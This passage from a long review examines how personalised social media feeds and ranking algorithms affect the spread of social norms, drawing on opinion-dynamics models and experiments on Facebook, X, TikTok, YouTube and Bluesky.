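is greater than zero. Here λ is the weight she gives to what others do and β the weight she gives to what they think. Actions count as 1 for the new norm and −1 for the old, and opinions lie anywhere in between. Her own opinion becomes a mixture of other people's opinions, with a weight of β/(β + 1), and her own action, with a weight of 1/(β + 1).

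Suppose a woman's feed is full of sympathisers with an average opinion of 0.6, but only 5 per cent of her neighbours follow the new norm, so their average action is −0.9. If λ is 2 and β is 3, the sum is −1.8 + 0.9 = −0.9, and she keeps to the old norm. Her opinion settles at 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.2, mildly in favour of the new one, so a model that tracked only opinions would wrongly class her as having adopted it. For her to act on the new norm, about 28 per cent of the people whose conduct she watches would have to follow it.

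Some modellers have come closer to studying what people believe about others. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) describes work by Wang and colleagues showing that a system that recommends new contacts can narrow the "perception gap", the difference between the opinions people see around them and the opinions in the whole population. But this gap doesn't measure what people conclude about others from the opinions they see.

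Modellers have also done little to check their work against data. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, distinguishes calibration (estimating a model's settings from evidence) from validation (testing its predictions). Many models have had neither, because their builders wanted only to show that a few simple rules could produce a pattern such as polarisation. *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025) likewise attributes the appeal of the early models to their clarity and mathematical convenience. Ye and Zino note that threshold models, such as the one in the example of 100 people, are hard to extend beyond imitation and social pressure.

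*Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models* (2026) properly tested several models by setting their parameters from the early years of a set of real opinion data and having them predict the later years. The models did well on simulated data but failed on the real data. Most of them "froze", meaning that their forecast for each year was a copy of the year before. For a norm that has lasted for generations, that forecast would be right nearly every year but would miss the year when the norm changed.

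Experiments with people can partly test these models. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* reports a preregistered, two-wave experiment that varied how a system chose and ranked posts. Personalised engagement-based ranking promoted posts that participants liked, but it left them with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any of the other methods. This agrees with the direction most of the models predict, but the experiment does not identify the mechanism, and it measured beliefs rather than adherence to a norm.

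### A measurement that would tell the models apart

The models differ most clearly in how often people who have not adopted a new norm see it as the number of adopters grows. In the example of 100 people, the change continued if the 70 holdouts saw the norm more often as others joined, and stopped if they did not.

Let *p* be the share of people who have adopted the new norm, and *q* the share of posts in a holdout's feed that show it. With a uniform feed, *q* equals *p*. In De Marzo and colleagues' model, someone whose feed has settled on the old norm sees the new one in only (1 − λ)*p* of her encounters. Under Perra and Rocha's matching rule, *q* can stay at zero as long as a holdout's friends produce enough posts showing the old norm to fill her timeline. If the platform promotes the new norm, *q* exceeds *p*. Under collaborative filtering, *q* rises fastest for the holdouts who most resemble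 the adopters. A platform could calculate *p* and *q* from its own records.

Researchers would also need to know how likely holdouts are to switch at each level of *q*. In the voter model and in Perra and Rocha's simulations, the probability of switching rises linearly with exposure, so even a small increase makes switching more likely. If people instead switch only once their exposure passes a threshold, a feed that spreads a norm's few posts evenly may persuade no one, while a feed that concentrates them on some users may start a change.

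The study would have to follow the same people over time. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) showed that a recommender can greatly change individuals' opinions while the overall distribution looks the same, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Surveying different people each year would miss these changes.

Finally, researchers would need to ask the holdouts how many of their neighbours they think have seen the same posts, and how many they think approve. They could change the feeds of whole towns, chosen at random, so that neighbours' exposure rose together in some places and not in others. If holdouts with the same *q* switched more often where their neighbours had also seen the posts, exposure alone would not explain norm change, and every recommender model described here would lack a necessary variable.

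## How much do personalised feeds divide what people see?

In several of the models, a new norm stalls because people who keep to the old one rarely see anyone who has dropped it. Many researchers who have studied whether real feeds keep people this far apart think the danger is small. Most of their evidence is about filter bubbles, and about whether personalisation or people's own choices do more to narrow what they see.

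### The case against the filter bubble

The internet activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" in his 2011 book of that name. In the spring of 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, he asked two friends to search for "BP". Both were educated, left-leaning white women from the American Northeast. One got links about the spill. The other got investment information, and the only mention of the spill on her first page of results was an advert from BP. Pariser feared that personalisation would leave each person in a separate world of information.

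The media scholar Bruns argues in *Filter Bubble* that researchers have looked on a large scale for evidence that search engines show people very different results, and have not found it. They compared search results using small teams of volunteers, invented user profiles and data donated by large groups of citizens. Most people got much the same results, mainly from big news brands. In one American study, Google News kept sending people to the same five outlets. Bruns thinks the real problem with search engines is too little variety, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about the loss of shared experience.

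Bruns gives a different reason for thinking that social media bubbles are unlikely. Most people's online contacts are a mixture of relatives, colleagues, old friends and people with the same hobby, and few users choose them for their politics. People who prefer agreeable material also don't necessarily avoid the rest. During the 2016 American election, some users told researchers they were frustrated that they could not get Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton out of their feeds. According to Bruns, the partisans one would most expect to find in a bubble engage most actively with mainstream media, though they read it as opponents. He concludes that hostile groups know a good deal about each other, and that blaming algorithms distracts people from abuse and misinformation.

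Studies of news audiences have found similar results. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared the audiences of the news sources that typical conservatives and typical liberals used in the United States. In their 2009 data, the share of conservatives in the audience was 7.5 percentage points higher for the conservatives' sources in online news and 10.4 points higher in national newspapers. The gap was far larger among the people with whom Americans discussed politics face to face. Most online readers used a few large, politically mixed sites, and even visitors to a white supremacist site often read the *New York Times*.

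The best-known evidence that users narrow their own exposure came from Facebook. In 2015, Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic, who worked there, published a study in *Science* of 10.1 million American users who had stated their politics on their profiles. They looked at links to political and other serious news. If people had seen a random selection of these links, about 45 per cent of what liberals saw and 40 per cent of what conservatives saw would have come from the other side. Among links shared by their friends, the figures were 24 per cent for liberals and 35 per cent for conservatives. Facebook's ranking then reduced the likelihood of seeing a link from the other side by 8 per cent for liberals and 5 per cent for conservatives. Users' choices about what to click reduced exposure to the other side by a further 6 per cent for liberals and 17 per cent for conservatives.

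In this study, what users chose to click mattered more than ranking for conservatives, but ranking mattered slightly more for liberals. The study is therefore only partial support for the claim it is often cited to prove, that choice matters more than ranking. For liberals, the largest reduction came from who their friends were. The data are from 2014, when the Facebook feed consisted mainly of posts from friends and followed pages. TikTok and its imitators mostly show videos by strangers, so having a mixed circle of relatives and colleagues does less to broaden what users see there.

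In *Algorithms vs. Peers*, Huang, Ji and Lin (2025) randomly divided 2.1 million users of WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social media app, into three groups for two weeks. One group received articles chosen by an algorithm. The other two received articles shared by their contacts, with the contacts' endorsements shown to one group and hidden from the other. Each article had one of 60 topic labels, and it counted as new to a user who had clicked on nothing with that label in the previous month. Contacts' articles were about 1.3 per cent more likely to be new than the algorithm's. But users ignored many of the new articles from contacts, and among the articles they clicked, the algorithm's were 2.8 per cent more likely to be new than those contacts shared without endorsements.

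Both differences are small, so neither method seems to trap people in their old interests. But an article can be on a new topic without challenging the reader's views, as when a football fan is shown one on gardening. An article attacking the wedding customs she grew up with would challenge her more, yet it may be filed under a topic she clicks on every week.

According to a review published by the London School of Economics, Bruns's case against the pessimists is less decisive than he suggests, but they still urgently need to revise their claims. That seems fair. The sceptics have good evidence that few people are sealed off from other views. They have less evidence on epistemic fragmentation, because two people's feeds can each be varied and balanced and still have almost nothing in common.

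### Experiments that changed people's feeds

During the 2020 American election, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let academics change what some consenting users saw. The results appeared in 2023. Andrew Guess and colleagues studied more than 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, and for three months gave some of them a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but less incivility. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

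Brendan Nyhan and colleagues ran another experiment on about 23,000 Facebook users. For three months, they showed some of them about a third fewer posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, which had supplied roughly half of what a typical user saw. None of the eight attitudes the team had planned to test changed measurably. A third team, led by Sandra González-Bailón, studied the political news available to 208 million American users. Liberals' and conservatives' news differed more in what Facebook showed them than in what their contacts had posted, and most in what they clicked, liked or shared. Ranking therefore did divide the audience, but undoing some of the division did not seem to change people's views.

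Experiments on video had similar results. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next from four recommendations. Some participants were shown two recommendations that took the same side as the video they had just watched, and others were shown three. Participants watched up to five videos, for 23 minutes on average.

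The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly moved their opinions. Compared with people who received balanced recommendations, liberals' choices became 6 percentage points more liberal and conservatives' 12 points more conservative. On a 0-to-1 scale of opinion, the only statistically significant shifts were 0.03 and 0.05, both in the same one of the three experiments of this kind. In a fourth experiment, some people watched videos that became steadily more extreme, and this had equally little effect on their opinions. The four experiments included 8,883 people in total.

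Liu and colleagues stress that they cannot rule out effects that build up over months or affect a small, susceptible group. They also did not study topics on which people have barely formed a view, where opinions may be easier to change. Most norms are topics of this kind. For example, few people have a worked-out position on who should pay for a wedding.

Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, found that feeds can affect how people feel about the opposing party. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 American users in the summer of 2024 and used a browser extension to rearrange their feeds as they scrolled. A language model identified political posts that expressed attitudes such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. For a week, the extension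 moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, on a thermometer from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties. Three-quarters of participants did not notice that the extension had affected their experience. The researchers did not study norms, but their result supports Delacroix's later view that the way people express disagreement may matter more than how much of it others see.

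### What X's own algorithm did

Piccardi and colleagues tested a ranking they had designed themselves, whereas Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the one X used in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the experiment. Unlike Meta's design, this one included people who were already using the chronological feed (24 per cent of participants), so the researchers could study what happens when people switch the algorithm on as well as when they switch it off.

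Among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, those whom the researchers moved to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party loyalty and feelings towards the other party did not change.

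Switching the algorithm off changed none of these attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues favour the explanation that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. The chronological feeds of people who had been exposed to the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not. If this explanation is right, the Meta experiments may have come too late to detect an effect, because their participants had used ranked feeds for years. The explanation is uncertain, since people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from others in ways the survey missed, and 1,206 is a fairly small sample for effects of this size.

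For some participants, the researchers recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds. The table gives averages except in the first row.

| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Likes on a typical (median) post | 40 | 933 |
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
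| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |

X's algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts shown to Democrats as well as to other users, so it shifted everyone's feed in the same direction rather than moving each person into a separate bubble. It also favoured posts that many people had already liked. A chronological feed contains only posts from accounts a person has picked, and two users may have picked none in common. The algorithm may therefore have given users more posts in common than the chronological feed did, although Gauthier and colleagues did not measure this.

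The algorithm clearly reduced news from professional organisations, by more than half. Such coverage helped spread the term "sexual harassment" beyond feminist circles. Activists and popular entertainers can also spread a new idea, but their audiences have often sought them out.

### How much two people's feeds have in common

The most useful measurement of overlap between feeds comes from *What's Political on TikTok*, by Greenfield, Wang and colleagues. In the summer of 2023 they asked 366 American adults to scroll through their own TikTok feeds and label each video as political or not. The participants labelled 15,154 videos, about 41 each, of which 11,312 were distinct. Only 16 per cent of the distinct videos reached two or more participants, but these made up 37 per cent of everything the participants watched, and 97 per cent of participants saw at least one of them.

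The 37 per cent figure is a weak measure of common ground because it depends on the number of participants. With 366 people, each viewing could match one by any of 365 others. In a sample of a million, nearly every video would have had a second viewer. A better measure for comparing neighbours is how many videos two people share.

A video seen by *k* participants creates *k*(*k* − 1)/2 matching pairs of people. The repeated videos had an average of 3.08 viewers, with a standard deviation of 2.10, which implies about 9,900 matches. The 366 participants form 66,795 possible pairs, so the average pair had

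9,900 / 66,795 ≈ 0.15 videos in common.

At most about one pair of participants in seven had therefore seen even one video in common, out of about 41 videos each. The participants lived all over the country and took part at different times over about two months, so what people see probably overlaps more when they scroll on the same evening in the same town.

Longer records give a similar picture. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *SILC*, measured how often different people request the same video, because this affects how cheaply videos can be delivered. They collected viewing histories from 100 TikTok users, each covering about six months or more, with a median of 46,600 different videos. Of all the videos in the collection, 23 per cent had been watched by more than one person. That implies an average of at least 120 shared videos per pair of users, a small fraction of 1 per cent of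 a typical history. The true average must be higher, because some videos had three or more viewers. When a second person watched a video, they did so within 24 hours of the first in just over half of cases, so several people could sometimes be talking about the same video for a brief period.

Feeds can differ even between users who behave the same way. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, set up pairs of automated accounts that behaved identically in the same country at the same time. Measured by shared hashtags, the paired feeds were only about 10 per cent alike, compared with 35 per cent in an audit more than three years earlier. The result depends heavily on how similarity is measured. In one comparison of accounts based in the United States, the feeds were 25 to 38 per cent alike on a strict measure, but 80 to 90 per cent alike when two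 videos counted as similar if they shared a single hashtag. Two people may therefore see videos on the same topics without seeing any of the same videos.

This also explains how varied feeds can still divide people. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) estimates that TikTok matches between 30 and 50 per cent of a user's first thousand videos to interests it has inferred. Much of the rest is experiment. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), researchers had test accounts watch videos on a divisive subject, then counted how many of the app's recommendations were on that subject. In the flat-earth test, 472 of 9,969 were, or about 5 per cent. In the vaccination test, about 1 per cent were. Neither account was in much of a bubble. But a feed that experiments on each user separately will still show them different things.

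Even people who see the same video may not see the same reactions to it. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) compared the comments TikTok showed to left-leaning and right-leaning accounts under 65 videos. The comments differed little or not at all under 33 videos with little activity. Under 14 busy videos where one side's supporters had written most of the partisan comments, the two groups of accounts saw the comments in markedly different orders. Viewers also interpret the same video differently. Greenfield and colleagues found that people who had watched the same video agreed 78 per cent of the time on whether it was political, but when at least two of them thought it was, their reasons usually differed.

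Who sees challenges to existing norms matters most for norm change. Participants in Greenfield and colleagues' study labelled 17 per cent of their videos as political, and the subjects they mentioned most often were gender and sexuality rights, race and the police. Women and liberals were significantly more likely than men and conservatives to describe their videos as about gender and sexuality rights. This pattern fits the worry that a recommender shows a challenge mainly to people who already sympathise with it, though women and liberals may have been quicker to notice the theme.

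Some feeds may expose all their users to fewer challenges to social norms. Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025) describes a study, led by Mert Can Cakmak, of recommendations on YouTube's short-video feed. Viewers who started with political videos tended to end up with ordinary entertainment. If that is typical, entertainment is a bigger obstacle for campaigners than bubbles of hostile opinion.

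Users do not always regret the separation. *Making Sense of Audience Change* (2026) analyses what users of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app, wrote about a change in its audience. Some thought the newcomers would hardly affect them because the feed kept different circles apart. Others found unwanted posts getting through and tried to retrain the feed by blocking words and accounts. These impressions do not establish how the system works, but a company that mixed its audiences more, as Sunstein would like, could expect complaints.

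Auditors also need to be clear about whether they are measuring what a feed recommends or what people open. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) used six months of records from a mobile news app to compare users' stated interests, the articles the app recommended and the articles users clicked. The variety of people's news differed across the three measures. An audit of recommendations alone could therefore count a story as shared by two neighbours when neither had opened it.

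### What changing one person's feed cannot show

In the experiments on Meta's platforms, YouTube videos and X, researchers change what randomly chosen people see and compare them with people whose feeds stay the same. The comparison is valid only if one person's outcome does not depend on what the researchers did to anybody else. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption and judged the risk of a violation minimal, which is reasonable when the outcome is whether somebody clicks on an article.

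It is much less reasonable when the outcome is whether somebody follows a social norm. Let *Y*(*d*, *s*) be the chance that a woman breaks with a custom, where *d* is 1 if her own feed has changed and 0 if it has not, and *s* is the share of the people around her whose feeds have changed. An experiment on scattered individuals measures

*Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0),

because almost nobody around each participant is taking part. The effect of changing the feed for everyone is

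*Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0) = [*Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0)] + [*Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(1, 0)].

The last bracket contains whatever happens because other people have seen the same thing.

Suppose a woman has a 5 per cent chance of skipping her next family wedding. If she alone sees a persuasive video, the chance rises to 7 per cent. If her aunts and cousins see it too, and she knows they have, it rises to 25 per cent. An experiment that changed only her feed would measure an effect of 2 percentage points, but showing the video to the whole family has an effect of 20. If everyone in a town saw the video, however, defenders of the custom might organise, making her less likely to skip the wedding than if she alone had seen it.

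Even a large experiment on individuals cannot show how feeds affect a whole society. The academics working with Meta studied tens of thousands of people, but each lived among relatives and colleagues whose feeds had not changed. They found that how Facebook ranked the posts a person saw over three months had little effect on that person's own political attitudes. They could not test whether a country where everyone had chronological feeds would revise its norms differently from one where nobody did. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm persuaded individual users, but their study has the same limit. It could not detect what happened when millions of users knew, or did not know, what the others were reading.

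Shared exposure may well have a large effect and private persuasion a small one, as the comparison between the loudspeaker and the CD in San Bartolomé Quialana suggested. Sceptics are right that nobody has demonstrated this for feeds, but the experiments they cite could not have detected it.

### A test on whole towns

A better experiment would randomise towns as well as individuals. For example, a platform could show posts questioning a local custom to no users in some towns, a quarter of users in others and three-quarters in the rest, choosing the users at random.

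- People who saw the posts in towns where few others did, against people who saw the same posts in towns where most others did. Any difference comes from the neighbours.
- People who saw nothing in the towns with many viewers, against people in towns with none. This shows whether a change spreads to those who were never exposed.
- Towns where each post carried a truthful note, such as "6 in 10 people in your town have seen this", against towns where it did not. This separates shared exposure from people's knowledge of it.

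Researchers would have to spend a year or more recording what people did in front of others, such as signing a public petition. The political changes on X appeared within seven weeks, but public behaviour could take longer to change if people need to see several neighbours act first.

Such a test would need many towns. People in the same town resemble one another, so interviewing more of them adds less and less information. If *m* is the number of people interviewed in each town and ρ is the correlation between their answers, a sample is worth only as much as one smaller by a factor of

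1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With 200 interviews in each of 100 towns and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is about 5, so 20,000 interviews are equivalent to about 4,000 independent ones. With 100 interviews in each of 200 towns, the factor is about 3, and the same 20,000 are equivalent to about 6,700.

A town-wide experiment would also be hard to contain, since a woman's cousins may live elsewhere and see different posts, though a platform could use its own records to group people by whom they talk to. Consent is a harder problem. Gauthier and colleagues could ask each participant, but a town-wide experiment would affect people who never agreed to it, with the aim of changing how they live. A less intrusive version could vary how many people see the same public-interest posts without promoting one side.

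Governments and companies sometimes change a whole country's feed without any experiment. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, TikTok removed an estimated 95 per cent of the international content previously available to its Russian users, according to Romano, Schueler and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Platform‐Mediated Proximities With the TikTok Global Observatory*. This drastically changed shared exposure, but it coincided with the war and new censorship laws, so nobody could isolate its effect on social norms.

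### Europe's option of a feed without profiling

Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer users at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. The rule began to apply to the first of these services in August 2023.

The law does not specify what should replace the profiled feed, and the replacement affects how much people see in common. Facebook and Instagram can show posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. This involves no profiling, but neighbours who follow different accounts will still see different posts. TikTok announced that users who turned off personalisation would see videos popular where they live and around the world, so neighbours who did this at the same time would probably see many of the same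 videos.

The feed that TikTok shows to visitors who have not logged in gives some idea of what people would see without personalisation. Romano and colleagues have collected it four times a day since December 2022, from 197 countries and territories. They think TikTok probably chooses these videos mainly by country and time of day. The countries' feeds cluster by region and political alignment, with some exceptions. Such a feed would restore some shared exposure within a country, but only to videos bland enough to suit almost everyone, and few of those are likely to question a norm.

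Little is publicly known about how many Europeans use the option. The best available clue comes from the United States, where 24 per cent of Gauthier and colleagues' participants were using X's chronological feed before the experiment began. Those using it tended to be older and better educated than the others, and they used X more often. The share may be lower elsewhere, because the sample consisted of active users and X showed the two feeds as neighbouring tabs.

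Platforms have little reason to make the option prominent, because people spend less time on a chronological feed. In October 2025, in a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice easier to find and to stop returning users to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. Finer controls also work poorly. In *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that TikTok's "Not Interested" button, the most effective way to make it drop a topic, was hard to find. Once their test accounts stopped using it, the topic often took over the feed again.

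Each person also makes this choice alone. If 24 per cent of a town's residents turned off profiling independently of one another, the chance that two given neighbours had both done so would be about 6 per cent (0.24 × 0.24), and neither would know that the other had.

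## Do ranked feeds distort beliefs about what others approve?

Someone whose feed shows her both sides of an argument is not in a filter bubble, but she can still be badly wrong about how many people are on each side. People follow social norms because of what they think others do and expect, so this mistake can change how they act. A woman who believes that half her town has given up large weddings may feel free to hold a small one. If the true figure is one in ten, she may face disapproval from her relatives that she did not expect.

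### A few people do most of the posting

Much of the distortion arises before any formula ranks a post. The psychologists Claire Robertson and Jay Van Bavel, with colleagues, compare social media to a funhouse mirror because a small number of very active users produce most of what everyone sees. Van Bavel told PBS that people with extreme political beliefs post by far the most, which misleads users about what the average person thinks (Yang, Young and Vela, *How a small but vocal minority of social media users distort reality*, 2024). Robertson gave another cause in GZERO Media's *Social media warped my perception of reality*, saying that the most extreme posts tend to get the most attention.

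Posting and ranking multiply each other. Let *s* be the share of people who attack a custom, *a* how many times as often they post about it as everyone else, and *b* how many times as likely the feed is to show each of their posts. Their share of what people see is then

*sab* / (*sab* + 1 − *s*).

Suppose 10 per cent of a town's residents criticise a wedding custom, the other 90 per cent defend it, and each critic posts ten times as often as each defender. With no ranking (*b* = 1), the critics write 53 per cent of the posts. If the feed makes their posts 1.8 times as likely to appear as the defenders' posts, they fill two-thirds of it. In this example, most of the distortion comes from how often the critics post, and a chronological feed would not remove it.

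Van Bavel also described an experiment in which his team paid people to unfollow some of the most partisan accounts on X. When the payments ended, most chose not to follow the accounts again, and they felt less hostile to the other party for up to 11 months. This is good evidence that a few accounts affect people's feelings, but it doesn't show that those accounts had misled anyone about a norm.

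### Why people do not correct for a skewed sample

Users could in principle allow for all this. Charness, Feri and colleagues (2026), in *The friendship paradox*, tested whether people make such a correction when they have everything they need to do it. The paradox is that people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do, because a popular person turns up in many people's circles. In one of the experiment's networks of 20 people, eight had one link, six had two, four had three and two had four, an average of 2. But if each person is counted once for every link, the average is

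(8 × 1² + 6 × 2² + 4 × 3² + 2 × 4²) / 40 = 2.5.

The 320 participants each chose a number from 0 to 30 in every round. A participant's earnings were

30 − |*x* − ½(*m* + 10(*d* − 1))|,

where *x* is her own number, *m* the average choice of the other 19 people and *d* her number of links. Well-connected people therefore had reason to choose high numbers, much as popular pupils may drink more than others. Half of the participants saw what everyone had chosen, and the other half saw only the choices of the people linked to them. All of them had a map of the network and knew everyone's earnings formula, so they could have worked out that their neighbours' choices were unusually high.

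Participants who saw only their neighbours still treated them as typical of the group. In the first ten rounds, their choices were on average within 0.12 of the best response to their neighbours, and 1.09 above the best response to the whole group. Charness and colleagues then moved half of the participants to new positions for ten rounds, so that they could see how much their view depended on their position. This had only a small effect, which disappeared once people returned to their old positions.

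People lost roughly one point out of a possible 30 in each round by making the mistake, so avoiding it may not have been worth much thought. In a smaller and more regular network of nine people, participants showed little sign of the bias unless they lacked the map. Social media users never have the map, and the imbalance is far greater there. Charness and colleagues cite a finding that 98 per cent of people on Twitter had fewer followers than the people they followed. But the experiment did not involve a norm, since nobody could approve or disapprove of a number. It is evidence about how people estimate what others do, which is only one of the two beliefs that hold a norm in place.

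### What a ranked feed teaches about posting

*Algorithm-mediated social learning in online social networks* (2023) set out the theory that ranking further distorts beliefs about what others approve. People pay particular attention to information that is moral, emotional, or about their own group or its prestigious members. This habit may have been useful in small communities, but an algorithm that maximises engagement exploits it by showing people far more such material than they would otherwise see.

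*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four preregistered studies with 7,295 participants in all. The researchers built a simulated social media site and ranked its posts with algorithms that gave weight to both passive and active engagement. The algorithms consistently over-represented political posts that were moral, emotional and favourable to the user's own side. Participants then overestimated how normal it was to post such content, and this helped to explain why they intended to post more of it themselves.

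The evidence is weakest for the last step, from beliefs about other people to intentions. Researchers can randomly assign a feed but not a belief, so something else about the feed, such as the anger it provoked, could have raised both participants' estimates and their intentions. The norm they misjudged is also narrow, since it concerns how people behave online. A user could learn that furious posts about immigration are common without changing her estimate of how many people oppose immigration.

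### The Bluesky experiment

William Brady, a professor of management at Northwestern University, and his colleagues studied this question on a real platform, Bluesky. They recruited 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly gave each of them one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The researchers designed the third, which they call "diversified extremity", to reduce the influence of people who post a great deal.

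According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the engagement-based feed contained roughly 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. Its users came to see their own network as more hostile to the other party and became less accurate at judging whether others found toxic posts acceptable.

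The university's two accounts of the experiment give opposite directions for that last error. The news release quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that users thought their network was less tolerant of toxicity than it was. The second version is probably right, because the release describes the direction as unexpected and Brady's explanation fits only the second. His explanation is that toxic posts usually draw objections, so users may have concluded from the fighting that their network disapproved.

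A feed full of toxic posts may lead a person to believe that toxic behaviour is more common, but less widely approved of, than she had thought. Seeing a behaviour often may therefore not be enough to make people think that others accept it, and the replies may matter as much as the posts. A woman who sees many posts about strangers skipping family weddings, each followed by furious comments, might conclude that the custom of attending is dying out, or that breaking it is dangerous.

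Despite these misperceptions, users of the engagement-based feed did not post, like or share significantly differently from the others over the eight weeks, and hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic or morally charged posts. This counts against the simulated studies, which linked a distorted sense of the norm to stronger intentions to post. The result may also reflect how short the trial was and how little most people post. Bluesky's users lean left, so people on a more evenly divided platform might have reacted differently.

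### Labels and mixtures

*Recommended to you* (Geber and Stahel, 2026) found no effect of recommendations on perceived norms. In late 2024, the researchers surveyed 1,021 social media users in Switzerland about digital immortality, the use of chatbots or avatars to let people interact with someone who has died. Each participant saw one post, and half of the posts supported digital immortality while half opposed it. One group saw the post labelled as recommended by an online friend, another as recommended by an algorithm, and a third as recommended by an algorithm because it was the most read. A fourth group saw the post without a recommendation label.

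Participants then rated how many people in their own circle, and how many social media users in general, discussed the subject or would consider it for themselves. They also rated how far each group approved. The label made no detectable difference, although the sample was large enough to detect small effects. It accounted for about 0.2 per cent of the variation in beliefs about discussing the subject and 0.1 per cent in beliefs about acting on it.

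Everyone in this study saw a single post and only the label above it differed, so it did not test whether feeds distort norms. The Bluesky and simulated studies, by contrast, changed the mixture of posts. The label was also a weak signal. When asked afterwards whether social contacts had recommended the post, people who had been told that a friend had done so gave an average answer of 3.03 on a scale from 1 to 7, below the midpoint, while others gave about 2. Geber and Stahel describe the study as a conservative test, and suggest that beliefs about norms may need repeated exposure before they change, or that the subject was too unfamiliar. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people read social approval into anything a platform shows them.

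People's intentions were correlated with the norms they perceived. On the 7-point scale, people who rated their own circle's approval of discussing digital immortality one point higher also rated their intention to discuss it 0.25 points higher, other things being equal. The figure was 0.16 for the perceived approval of social media users in general, and the link with how many of those users they thought discussed it was too small to distinguish from zero. Only the perceived norms of their own circle were linked to whether they would consider digital immortality for themselves or a loved one. These correlations may arise because people who like an idea assume that their friends do too. But if they reflect real influence, a feed full of strangers should distort behaviour less than the studies of perception suggest, unless it also changes what people believe about their friends and relatives.

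### Bridging-based ranking

One proposed remedy is bridging-based ranking, which orders content by whether people who usually disagree both approve of it. Suppose a town has two equal camps. Ninety per cent of one camp and 20 per cent of the other like a post attacking a custom, and half of each camp likes a post about how two families compromised. Ranking by total likes puts the attack first, by 55 per cent to 50. A simple bridging formula might multiply the two camps' rates. The attack would then score 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the compromise 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the compromise would rank first.

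*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* tested an algorithm that selects posts for agreement. It reduced the moral, emotional and partisan posts in people's feeds, but participants then underestimated how common some of those posts were. Such a feed is also a skewed sample, and people apparently treated it as typical too.

Bridging did better on a different measure, the effect on people's own beliefs. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 500 people reacted to short argumentative posts on political and social topics. About 1,000 others then reported their beliefs before and after seeing feeds that different algorithms had compiled from those posts. Engagement-based ranking left people with more polarised beliefs, and the results partly supported the hope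 that bridging would bring people closer to consensus. However, people's own opinions can converge while they remain wrong about what others think.

Bridging has a more serious drawback for norm change, because people who follow a norm rarely approve of new challenges to it. Posts defending the suffragettes who broke windows would have scored badly on any formula that required their opponents' approval. Bridging would let through challenges that appeal to something both camps value, and these may well be the more persuasive ones. But it would make a custom look more secure than it is while its critics were unpopular.

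The diversified feed on Bluesky reduces the weight of the loudest users without checking whether opponents agree. It cut toxic and outraged posts compared with the engagement-based feed and helped people judge more accurately how appropriate others thought it was to post toxic content. After the election, its users also said they enjoyed the platform more than users of the engagement-based feed did. Accounts of how it worked differ. Kellogg Insight says it made no decisions about content, while Northwestern University says it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If Northwestern is right, some of the fall in toxicity came directly from selecting against toxic posts.

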